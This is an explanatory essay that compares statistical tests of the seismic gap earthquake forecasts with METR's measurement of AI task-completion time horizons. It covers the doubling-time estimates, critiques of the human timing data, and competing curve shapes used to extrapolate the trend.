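Nishenko and Sykes disputed the first test in 1993, mainly over how to interpret the map and which earthquakes to use. They maintained that the forecast meant magnitude 7.5 or more. Jackson and Kagan published a rebuttal the same year. Rong and colleagues later pointed out that the 1979 forecast explicitly applied to shallow earthquakes of magnitude 7 or greater, but they also ran the test at 7.5.

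At magnitude 7.5, at most two of the 17 red zones had filled. If a quarter of the other zones fill and red zones are 1.5 times as likely to fill, the chance that two or fewer red zones fill is 2 per cent. If red zones are twice as likely to fill, the chance is 0.1 per cent. This evidence is weaker than at magnitude 7.0 because there are fewer earthquakes, but it also counts against the claim that red zones are more likely to fill.

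Nishenko's forecast left much less room for this kind of argument. In *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1995) tested the forecast's first five years. The forecast implied that 9.2 zones would have earthquakes of at least the expected magnitude in that time, but only two did. By 2003 supporters of the gap hypothesis had not published a reply.

### Scoring a list of probabilities

Rong and colleagues then scored ten years of the forecast, using 98 zones and two earthquake catalogues, one from the US government and one from Harvard University. They treated "less than 1 per cent" as 0.5 per cent and averaged the probabilities where Nishenko had given a range.

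The test compared the gap forecast with a Poisson model. For each zone, the model used a rate r estimated from the earthquakes of 1977 to 1988, smoothed across the map. It then calculated the chance of at least one qualifying earthquake in ten years. Both forecasts used only data from before 1989.

#### The number test

The number test compares the number of zones that filled with the number forecast. Nishenko's ten-year probabilities add up to about 17.5 zones, and the Poisson probabilities to 3.3. Five zones filled in each catalogue.

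To judge whether such a difference could be due to chance, Rong and colleagues simulated 100,000 records from each model. For each zone, they drew a random number between 0 and 1 and counted the zone as filled if the number was below the forecast probability. They rejected a model if the real total fell among the lowest or highest 2.5 per cent of its simulated totals. Almost no simulation of the gap model had as few as five filled zones, but five was an ordinary total for the Poisson model.

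The shortfall was worst where Nishenko was most confident. In the version of his forecast that Rong and colleagues tested, ten zones had a probability of at least 50 per cent, which implied that six or seven of them would fill. One did according to the government catalogue, and two according to the Harvard catalogue.

#### The likelihood test

A forecast can get the total right and still put the earthquakes in the wrong places. The likelihood test checks the zones one by one. If p is the forecast probability for a zone and c is 1 if the zone filled and 0 if it did not, the score is

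L = Σ [c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

with the sum running over all the zones. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to exactly the record that occurred. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. A zone that fills adds log p, so a confident forecast costs little when it is right. A zone that stays empty adds log(1 − p), so the same confidence costs a lot when it is wrong. Four zones from the government catalogue show how it works.

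| Zone | Filled? | Gap probability | Gap score | Poisson probability | Poisson score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delarof Islands, Alaska | Yes | 0.72 | −0.33 | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| Parkfield, California | No | 0.93 | −2.66 | 0.118 | −0.13 |
| Jama, Ecuador | No | 0.57 | −0.84 | 0.010 | −0.01 |
| Etorofu, Kuril Islands | Yes | 0.005 | −5.30 | 0.074 | −2.61 |

The gap model scores much better than the Poisson model for the Delarof Islands and worse for the other three zones. Its total score over the four zones is −9.1, against −5.2 for the Poisson model.

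The likelihood test compares the real record's score under a model with the scores of records simulated from that model. Rong and colleagues rejected a model if the real record's score fell in the lowest 5 per cent. Most zones have probabilities below one half, so an empty zone usually scores better than one with an earthquake. A model that forecasts too many earthquakes can therefore pass, because the empty zones make up for the earthquakes in unexpected places. For this reason, the likelihood test makes sense only alongside the number test.

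#### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio test sets the models against each other by subtracting one score from the other:

R = L(gap) − L(Poisson)

A positive R favours the gap model. For the actual record, R was −16 with the government catalogue and −11 with Harvard's. R is a natural logarithm, so the Poisson model gave what happened a probability several million times higher than the gap model did with the first catalogue, and tens of thousands of times higher with the second. The failed Parkfield forecast accounts for only about 2.5 of the 16 points, so the result does not depend on it.

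Rong and colleagues also compared these values with the simulations. They rejected the gap model because almost none of the records simulated from it had an R as low as the real record's.

#### Results at two magnitudes

An estimate of the typical magnitude can easily be off by a few tenths, and Nishenko had not said exactly how large an earthquake had to be to count. Rong and colleagues therefore repeated all three tests with the threshold half a magnitude unit lower. This raised the number of filled zones to 13 in one catalogue and 12 in the other. The probabilities in the gap forecast stayed the same, but the number of filled zones expected under the Poisson model rose to 10.

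| Test | Gap model, expected magnitude | Poisson model, expected magnitude | Gap model, 0.5 lower | Poisson model, 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Likelihood | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Likelihood ratio | Failed | Passed | Failed | Passed |

Lowering the magnitude threshold makes the total number of earthquakes match the forecast, but the forecast still fails. Kagan and Jackson had found the same after five years, when the gap model failed the number test, the likelihood-ratio test or both at every threshold they tried.

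### What the scores leave open

The gap model got some things right. It had given probabilities of between 47 and 72 per cent to three of the five zones that were filled in the Harvard catalogue. Only about 2.5 per cent of the Poisson simulations were more favourable to the gap model than that record. With the government catalogue, the figure was about 20 per cent, which is unremarkable.

Molchan (2011), in *On the Testing of Seismicity Models*, recommends separating the total number of earthquakes from their distribution over the map, since a bad total can hide a good distribution. We can do this roughly with Nishenko's table by shrinking all his probabilities by the same factor until they add up to five. The gap model still does no better than the Poisson model, which ignores the time since the last earthquake. It scores about level on the Harvard catalogue and about four points behind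 on the other. Most of the gap model's poor original score therefore came from forecasting too many earthquakes, but nobody could have made this correction in 1989 because it uses the outcome.

Molchan also argues that when most zones have one earthquake or none, the likelihood test may keep accepting a wrong model however many earthquakes occur. Molchan's objection to the likelihood-ratio test is that it examines only the places where two models differ and can reject each model in favour of the other. Rejecting the gap model therefore does not prove the Poisson model.

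Rong and colleagues agree that the Poisson model is unproven. It failed the likelihood test at the lower threshold, partly because earthquakes struck places where it had assigned them almost no probability. It assigned a probability of 0.4 per cent to one zone in Peru, where the Harvard catalogue lists a qualifying earthquake in 1996. Rong and colleagues also have evidence that large earthquakes cluster in time, which neither model allows for.

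### Why the gap model expected too many earthquakes

In their 1995 paper, Kagan and Jackson gave three reasons for the excess. One was that Nishenko made forecasts for some zones because they had had two or more earthquakes in the past few centuries. This made zones with an unusually busy record more likely to get a forecast, and a busy spell is often partly luck.

He also left out the quiet periods before the first known earthquake and after the last one. Suppose a 200-year record has great earthquakes in years 80 and 120. The only complete interval is 40 years, but the average rate is one earthquake per century.

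Finally, Nishenko assumed that each zone releases all its slip in earthquakes of one typical size. If a third of the plate motion in the Fox Islands happened in smaller earthquakes or without any earthquake, the 30-year interval would become 45 years. He warned in his report that estimates made by dividing slip by plate speed ignore slip without earthquakes and so represent "minimum repeat time and maximum probability estimates".

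The sizes of earthquakes in the zones are also evidence against the idea that each zone has a characteristic earthquake of a typical size. Kagan found that the sizes follow the same distribution as those of earthquakes worldwide, with no sign of a favoured magnitude. Rong and colleagues conclude that characteristic earthquakes either do not exist or are much larger and rarer than Nishenko thought.

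The magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan in 2011 fits that conclusion. Nishenko's report treats the part of the coast that broke as separate zones. Earthquakes had come about every 40 years in the zone off Miyagi, with "remarkable regularity", and he expected the next between 2004 and 2034, at about magnitude 7.4. It came within those years, but its moment was about 250 times what he expected. It also broke the zone just to the south, off Shioya, where he expected no similar earthquake until sometime between 2340 and 4360.

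Kagan and colleagues argue that this earthquake and the one off Sumatra in 2004 should have ended the idea of characteristic earthquakes, since both crossed several supposed boundaries between segments. Nishenko did not forecast for Indonesia, so the Sumatra earthquake does not count against his probabilities. He had said that neighbouring segments might occasionally break together, but gave no probability for it. Kagan and colleagues still give him "enormous credit" for putting the gap model in a form that could be proved wrong.

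### The case for the gaps

The gap idea also had evidence in its favour. *Earthquake recurrence and risk assessment in circum-Pacific seismic gaps* (1989) reviews well-documented cases in which the same stretch of plate boundary broke more than once. Slip and extent usually varied from one great earthquake to the next, but sequences of major earthquakes filled the gaps "with remarkable order", and most of these earthquakes came late in the cycle. The review covered past earthquakes, however, so it was not a prospective test.

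In the mid-1990s, four earthquakes of nearly magnitude 8 struck places where even larger ones had struck 10 to 30 years before. The seismologist Susan Schwartz examined how slip varied along each fault and found that three of the four had broken parts that moved little the first time, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Recent Quakes Don’t Appear To Violate Seismic Gap Hypothesis*. Off northern Honshu, for example, the magnitude 7.7 earthquake of 1994 broke a part of the fault that had moved little in the magnitude 8.2 earthquake of 1968.

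If Schwartz is right, it is still true that a patch does not slip again soon after it has slipped. But a forecaster would need to know how much each patch slipped last time, and she accepted that this might make the hypothesis hard to apply. Nishenko had treated the Honshu stretch as one zone that broke in 1968, and he gave it a less than 1 per cent chance of breaking again between 1989 and 1999.

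### Myanmar and Kamchatka in 2025

The magnitude 7.7 earthquake that struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025 broke a known seismic gap on the Sagaing Fault that had been quiet since 1839, so the gap idea was right about the location. But Li, Jónsson and colleagues (2025), in *Seismic gap breached by the 2025 Mw 7.7 Mandalay (Myanmar) earthquake*, found that the rupture continued about 160 kilometres beyond the gap, into stretches that had broken in 1930 and 1946, for a total length of about 460 kilometres.

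A planner who expected only the gap to rupture would have underestimated both the size of the earthquake and the area at risk. The geologist Jean-Philippe Avouac, who studied the rupture, says in Caltech's *Imaging and Modeling of Myanmar Quake Gives Clues About Behavior* that even a simple fault can rupture very differently from one earthquake to the next. He considers historical records far too short to show the full range of ruptures, and suggests models based on fault physics as an alternative to statistical ones.

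The great Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025 broke nearly the same area as the one in 1952. The plates had moved only about 6 metres in between, but Yagi and colleagues calculated in *Breaking the Cycle* that the fault slipped more than 9 metres over a broad region. A simple recurrence model assumes that each earthquake returns the fault to zero, but at least 3 metres of this slip must have been left over from before 1952. Schwartz's explanation does not fit easily either, since Yagi and colleagues found that the largest slip was in the same area both times. However, the slip pattern of 1952 is uncertain, and the tsunami in Hawaii was stronger that year than in 2025, which suggests that the two patterns differed.

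### Why one earthquake decides little

Some seismic gaps will fill even if the gap hypothesis is useless, so the apparent success in Myanmar and the apparent failure in Kamchatka are not enough to judge it. According to one catalogue, four of the 17 red zones on the 1979 map filled within twenty years, and a supporter could have presented each as a successful forecast. They look like failures only when compared with the orange and green zones, which filled more often.

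Whether an earthquake counts as a successful forecast can also depend on the borders of the zones. The 1996 Aleutian earthquake filled the Delarof Islands zone, to which Nishenko had given a high probability, so it was one of his best results. But Schwartz examined it as one of four apparently premature earthquakes, because a magnitude 8.2 earthquake had struck the central Aleutians ten years before.

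The Kamchatka forecast is just as ambiguous. For the 1952 zone, Nishenko's report lists earthquakes in 1737, 1841 and 1952, and gives an average interval of 108 years and an expected window of 2021 to 2116 for the next one. The 2025 earthquake came early in that window. But he also noted that the 1841 earthquake might not have been comparable to the other two. Without it, the interval would be 215 years, and an earthquake in 2025 would be very early.

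Even if we accept the 108-year average, the date is weak evidence about which kind of model is right. Starting from 1952, his lognormal curve gives a 0.5 to 0.7 per cent chance that the next great earthquake would come in 2025, and a Poisson model with the same average gives about 0.5 per cent.

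## How an AI capability trend is measured and extended

Data on AI capability accumulate much faster than data on large earthquakes, because AI companies release several leading systems a year, while a fault may have one large earthquake in a century. The best-known AI capability trend is METR's time horizon. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, works out what length of task each system completes half the time, and fits a line to the results.

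### From timed tasks to a success curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Fixing an error in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The longest task takes about 30 hours.

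METR employees timed themselves on the shortest tasks. Outside professionals with an average of about five years' experience did the longer ones, in the same computer environment as the AI systems. Together they spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the two times multiplied together, so one hour and four hours give two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The researchers estimated the human time themselves for 21 tasks that had no usable timing.

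Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, using a program that lets it run commands on a computer. Another program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. If t is the human time for a task and h is the AI system's time horizon, its probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve on the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to ten counts as the same step as going from one hour to ten. When t equals h, the probability is one half whatever the value of β, which is why h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

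OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. If β were 1, o3 would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take people 28 minutes, half of those that take 110 minutes, and 20 per cent of those that take a little over seven hours. The measured 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizons, so β was about 0.8 to 1.

METR finds h and β for each system by maximising

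Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

over all the tasks, where S is the share of attempts that succeeded and w is a weight. Apart from the weight, this is the score that Rong and colleagues used to test the seismic gap forecasts, with tasks in place of zones. The weight for a task in a family of n similar tasks is 1/√n, so a family of four counts as two tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from even. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed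 every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The next step uses only the leading systems, those at or near the top when they came out. METR plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₂ h = a + b × date

The doubling time is 1/b. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. Comparing only the first and last models gives nearly the same answer without any fitting. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, about 74 months later, had one of 110 minutes. That is 11.7 doublings, or one every 6.3 months on average.

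Kwa and colleagues estimated the interval with a bootstrap. They drew task families at random from the original set, so that some came up twice and others not at all, then drew tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. They repeated the calculation on each of 10,000 samples drawn this way. A sample with many easy tasks raises every system's horizon and one with many hard tasks lowers it, so the trend line mostly moves up or down without changing its slope. They therefore trusted the doubling time more than any single horizon.

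Kwa and colleagues then extended the line to a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. The line reached that horizon in about mid-2029, with an 80 per cent range about two years wide. This range accounted for noise in the measurements but not for a possible change in the trend. They noted that the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026, but they had only seven leading systems from those years.

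### The choice of years

METR released version 1.1 in January 2026, with 228 tasks. It included more long tasks and left out some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put the new rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from about 3.3-fold a year. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI systems need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

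A forecast that extends the trend depends heavily on whether the doubling time is 3.6 months or seven. Suppose a system released in December 2026 has a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and a forecaster wants to know when horizons will reach 2,000 hours, a working year. That is a fiftyfold increase, or 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months at 3.6 months each and about 40 months at seven. The forecast date would be August 2028 with the shorter doubling time and spring 2030 with the longer one.

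Estimates for the intervening years fall between these two. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) split the record by year.

| Period or version | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | 207 days | 3.4 times | 38 months |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9 times | 34 months |
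| January to August 2025 (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5 times | 25 months |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 (*METR Time Horizons*) | 3.6 months | 10 times | 20 months |

Kwa and colleagues gave a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, which would put the fiftyfold increase 2.6 to 3.7 years away. The doubling time from version 1.1 is about 110 days, well below that interval, and would put the increase 1.7 years away. Neither figure is an error, because the interval reflected only the uncertainty in the average rate from 2019 to early 2025, not how far later rates would differ from that average.

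A short window tracks recent change better but includes fewer systems, so its slope is less certain. For systems from 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days, while Greenblatt estimated 185. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems, Kwa and colleagues got about 70 days for late 2023 through 2024. They suspected that this was too short because the annotators had probably underestimated how long the easy problems take, which would make the horizons of weak systems too low and the growth too steep.

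A forecaster also needs a reason to think the recent rate will last. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the speed-up since 2024 might come from companies training their systems to carry out long sequences of actions with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. They thought further training of this kind would more likely speed up the trend than slow it. But they acknowledged that the gain might be a one-off, in which case growth would slow again once companies had made the easy improvements.

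### How good the human times are

Every value on the plot's vertical axis depends on how long the tasks take people, and most criticism has focused on those times. In version 1.1, METR typically had about four people attempt a task. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks it had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

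In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry measured the noise in the task times. About 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's best estimate, and 80 per cent of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks probably take less time than recorded, because an extreme value in noisy data is often extreme partly by luck. This would make the estimated horizons of the strongest systems too long. Barry's rough correction lowered them by about 30 per cent, but he could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

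Other faults make the horizons too short. METR leaves out failed attempts when it averages how long people take on a task, although someone who gives up after six hours may have needed longer. On many of the longest tasks, fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because their contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast, so many made a quick guess or gave up early to move on to a task that would pay better. But when they calculated a time horizon for these people in the same way as for an AI system, it came to only about an hour and a half, even though METR would pay them for up to eight hours on a task.

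The answer also depends on whose times are used. In a small experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The success rates of AI systems matched what the contractors' times would predict, but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

Nathan Witkin, who published *Against the METR Graph* in January 2026, does not accept that the similar exponential trends METR found in several other domains make up for such problems. He argued in Transformer, a publication about AI, that annotators had guessed many of the human task times in those domains instead of measuring them. He added that the tasks were about as unrealistic as METR's, and that AI companies trained their systems heavily on all of them. He concluded that the errors were too closely correlated for the other trends to count as independent support.

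Several trends with the same fault can agree and still be wrong. Whether the fault matters for a forecast depends on whether it affects short and long tasks equally.

### Why the slope holds up better than the horizons

If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon. On the logarithmic graph, all the points move up by the same distance and the slope stays the same. The date when the line reaches a milestone changes by only a few months.

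Kwa and colleagues worked through an example with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month would take eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon is half as long, one more doubling adds 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tested this on the real data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), recalculating the horizons with allowance for uncertainty in the human times and then trying several variations. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

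A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. This shifts the date of any later milestone by a little over four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by a little over eight months if it is seven. Both shifts are much smaller than the 20-month difference that comes from the choice of doubling time.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test one such bias, because the public data do not show whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and true progress has been faster than the plot shows. In a January 2026 note on limitations for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that such errors hardly matter because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. He also passed on his colleague Tom Cunningham's objection that most of the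 longer tasks have no recorded times, so a consistent mistake in estimating their length could give a false picture of how much progress sped up in 2025.

An error in one model's measured time horizon has little effect on the long-run doubling time but changes the recent one much more. The horizon doubled 11.7 times from GPT-2 to o3. If o3's horizon were wrong by a factor of two, there would be 10.7 or 12.7 doublings, which changes the doubling time by less than a tenth. The horizon then rose from o3's 110 minutes to the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 about ten months later, which is only 2.7 doublings of a little under four months each. If the 12 hours should have been six, there were 1.7 doublings of nearly six months each. The recent rate matters most for a forecast, and it depends heavily on the human completion times for a small number of long tasks.

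### Tasks that are equally hard

Even if the human times were measured perfectly, a task that takes people longer would not always be harder for an AI system. METR assumed a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily for most task lengths but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI system that can do a three-minute task therefore usually needs little further improvement to do a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes much more improvement.

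To test the flexible curve on data it had not been fitted to, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their curve was more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The horizon estimates changed most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates lie outside METR's original 95 per cent intervals.

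They also found that repeated attempts add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If the attempts were independent, all of one system's attempts at a task would agree about 60 per cent of the time, but they agreed 83 per cent of the time. Eight attempts at one task are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to eight, much as the 12 earthquakes in one Philippine zone were not 12 independent tests of the seismic gap map.

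Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their model gives each AI system an ability score before converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. This suggests that METR's plot tracks general ability at software tasks, and that the labels in minutes and hours are a less precise conversion of that ability. That may be why the trend persists through so many changes to the method. It also makes a prediction such as "a 2,000-hour horizon in August 2028" harder to interpret, because the date comes from the ability trend and the 2,000 hours from the conversion.

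### The top of the range

The task length at which a system succeeds 50 per cent of the time is easy to find when the system succeeds on most short tasks and fails on most long ones. Once it succeeds on nearly everything, there are too few hard tasks to show where its success rate drops to half. Most tasks in the original set had taken contractors eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger version 1.1, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours, as nearly saturated within weeks of its release.

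METR's estimates for recent models have wide error bars. It estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the specific number literally. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using.

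Choices that hardly matter in the middle of the range matter a lot near its end. Barry showed this with Opus 4.6 by changing its record so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and this improvement lowered its horizon from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve gives a strong system almost no chance of failing a very short task, so one such failure makes the fit much worse, just as a zone with no earthquake hurt Nishenko's score most where he was most confident. The fitting procedure compensates by picking a shallower curve, which falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

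METR had made a related mistake by including a term in its software that penalised steep curves, which lengthened the horizons of the strongest systems. Removing the term in March 2026 shortened recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Barry also tried about ten other shapes for the success curve, which gave Opus 4.6 horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, most of them shorter than METR's. Using only METR's private tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this excluded five public research tasks. Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.6, told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

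Most of these results stayed within METR's wide intervals, and Barry thought the choice of tasks added more uncertainty than the choice of curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a post critical of the method, also pointed out that many success curves produce the same exponential trend. The shape of the trend line is a separate choice that the data do not determine.

The November update removed the ceiling by adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Timing people on longer tasks is more expensive. Having four people spend a month each on one task would take more than a quarter as many hours as the entire original study, so as the trend reaches longer tasks, estimates of how long people need are likely to replace measured times.

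### Next to the earthquake record

Bakun and Lindh based the Parkfield forecast on only five intervals between earthquakes, and leaving out the 1934 earthquake moved their date by five years. No single AI system affects the long-run doubling time that much. Luck could also easily explain the even spacing of a few earthquakes on one fault, but it is a less likely explanation for the leading AI systems' horizons rising more than 3,000-fold in six years.

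Choosing the first year of an AI trend gives a forecaster about as much freedom as leaving out the 1934 Parkfield earthquake gave Bakun and Lindh. A different first year can halve the forecast time to a milestone without any change in the measurements. The Nankai Trough forecast is a closer match to the AI case, since the committee there had two defensible average intervals between earthquakes and published a forecast from each. Someone who extends the time horizon trend could likewise publish one forecast with a doubling time of 3.6 months and another with seven months, and say what would have to be true of AI training for each rate to continue.

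Both fields also use estimates in place of some measurements. Nishenko's estimates from plate speeds mostly erred in one direction, which led him to expect too many earthquakes. METR's experts estimate how long a task takes people when too few people finished it. Some known biases make METR's human times too long and others make them too short, and nobody has measured the net effect.

Selection is another weakness the two trends share. Seismologists wrote about Parkfield partly because its record was so regular. METR says that, like most benchmark designers, it mostly builds tasks that AI systems cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two. Tasks that AI systems will never manage, or will manage only in ten years, are therefore probably rare in the set, which could make progress look smoother than it is across all work. ErnestScribbler, Barry, and Nguyen and Fithian all used METR's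 tasks, so their agreement shows that the slope does not depend on METR's arithmetic, but a different set of tasks might still give a different slope.

In another respect, the AI forecaster has the harder job because the milestone is far beyond the data. A 2,000-hour horizon is 67 times as long as the longest task in version 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to stay nearly straight beyond the tasks measured so far. If tasks of 200 to 2,000 hours are about equally hard for AI systems, as tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were, horizons could pass through that range in a few months. If difficulty rises more steeply there, crossing the range would take much longer at the same steady rate of improvement.

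## Choosing the shape of the curve

On METR's logarithmic graph, a straight line means that the time horizon doubles at a constant rate. Under superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the line bends upwards. If progress levels off, the line flattens towards a ceiling. A forecaster has to choose a shape before reading off a date, and the measurements so far fit several.

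### How different curves share the same past

The usual levelling-off curve is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which is almost exactly exponential at first. If K is the ceiling, h the time horizon on the S-curve and E the exponential that it follows at the start, then

h = E × (1 − h/K)

When the S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10 per cent below the exponential. Halfway to the ceiling, it is one doubling below. METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon spans a factor of 11, so we could not detect a shortfall of one doubling in the newest system.

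An upward bend is just as hard to see early on. In the table, both curves start at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, but on the superexponential curve each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Months from start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

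After a year the curves differ by about 20 per cent, far less than the error in a single measurement. After three years one curve has reached a week and a half of work and the other has reached about five years of work.

### Four curves through METR's data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the version 1.1 results. In the model, each AI system has an ability, each task has a difficulty that rises with the time a human needs to complete it, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. Moss let ability change over time along a straight line (which gives exponential growth in horizons), a quadratic curve, a power law, or an S-curve with a ceiling.

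Moss scored each shape by how well it would predict results left out of the fit, summing log probabilities much as in the seismic gap tests. The four scores differed by at most about six points, which Moss considered too little to choose between them. The difference is even weaker evidence than it seems, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent. Here are the dates at which each curve reaches two horizons. Some forecasters associate the longer one, 125 years, with the full automation of coding.

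| Shape of ability over time | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
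| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The dates for the one-month horizon are within ten months of each other, leaving aside the S-curve, but the dates for the 125-year horizon are spread over two and a half years. Each interval assumes that its own shape is right. For the 125-year horizon, the intervals for the straight line and the quadratic curve overlap by only nine months, so a forecaster who reports just one leaves out most of the uncertainty. Moss also thinks all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

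Moss tried one more curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date. This kind of analysis starts with a guess about the date and updates it using the data, but here the data hardly changed the guess.

A METR researcher commented that the record goes back to 2019, and that probably only an exponential or a slightly accelerating power law would fit all of it well. When Moss added the older systems, the scores differed even less, by about three points. But the longer record has a kink in 2024 that none of the smooth curves follows well. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR's own doubling times are 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023, with 95 per cent intervals that do not quite overlap.

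The speed-up is therefore probably real, but that doesn't show that growth is superexponential. A single switch from one constant growth rate to a faster one would produce the same record, and such a switch can reverse. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of companies' training compute and can no longer be scaled up so fast.

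Moss also argued that METR's 80 per cent horizons were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others that take people equally long. METR's statisticians disputed the size of the correction, and one who built a similar model got 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's. Even Moss's correction delays the straight line's 125-year date by only 20 months, less than the 31 months between that date and the quadratic curve's.

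### The case for levelling off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading systems that METR had measured up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was already in the past, on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

The two fits measured error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a weak system as for a strong one. Ge and his co-authors minimised the squared error in minutes, so missing GPT-2's two seconds by five minutes counts no more than missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by five, although the first miss is a factor of about 150. The date of the inflection therefore depended almost entirely on the few strong systems released since late 2024.

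A simple S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. Leading systems had horizons of about two hours in June 2025, so an inflection point then would put the ceiling at about four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, was about 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling.

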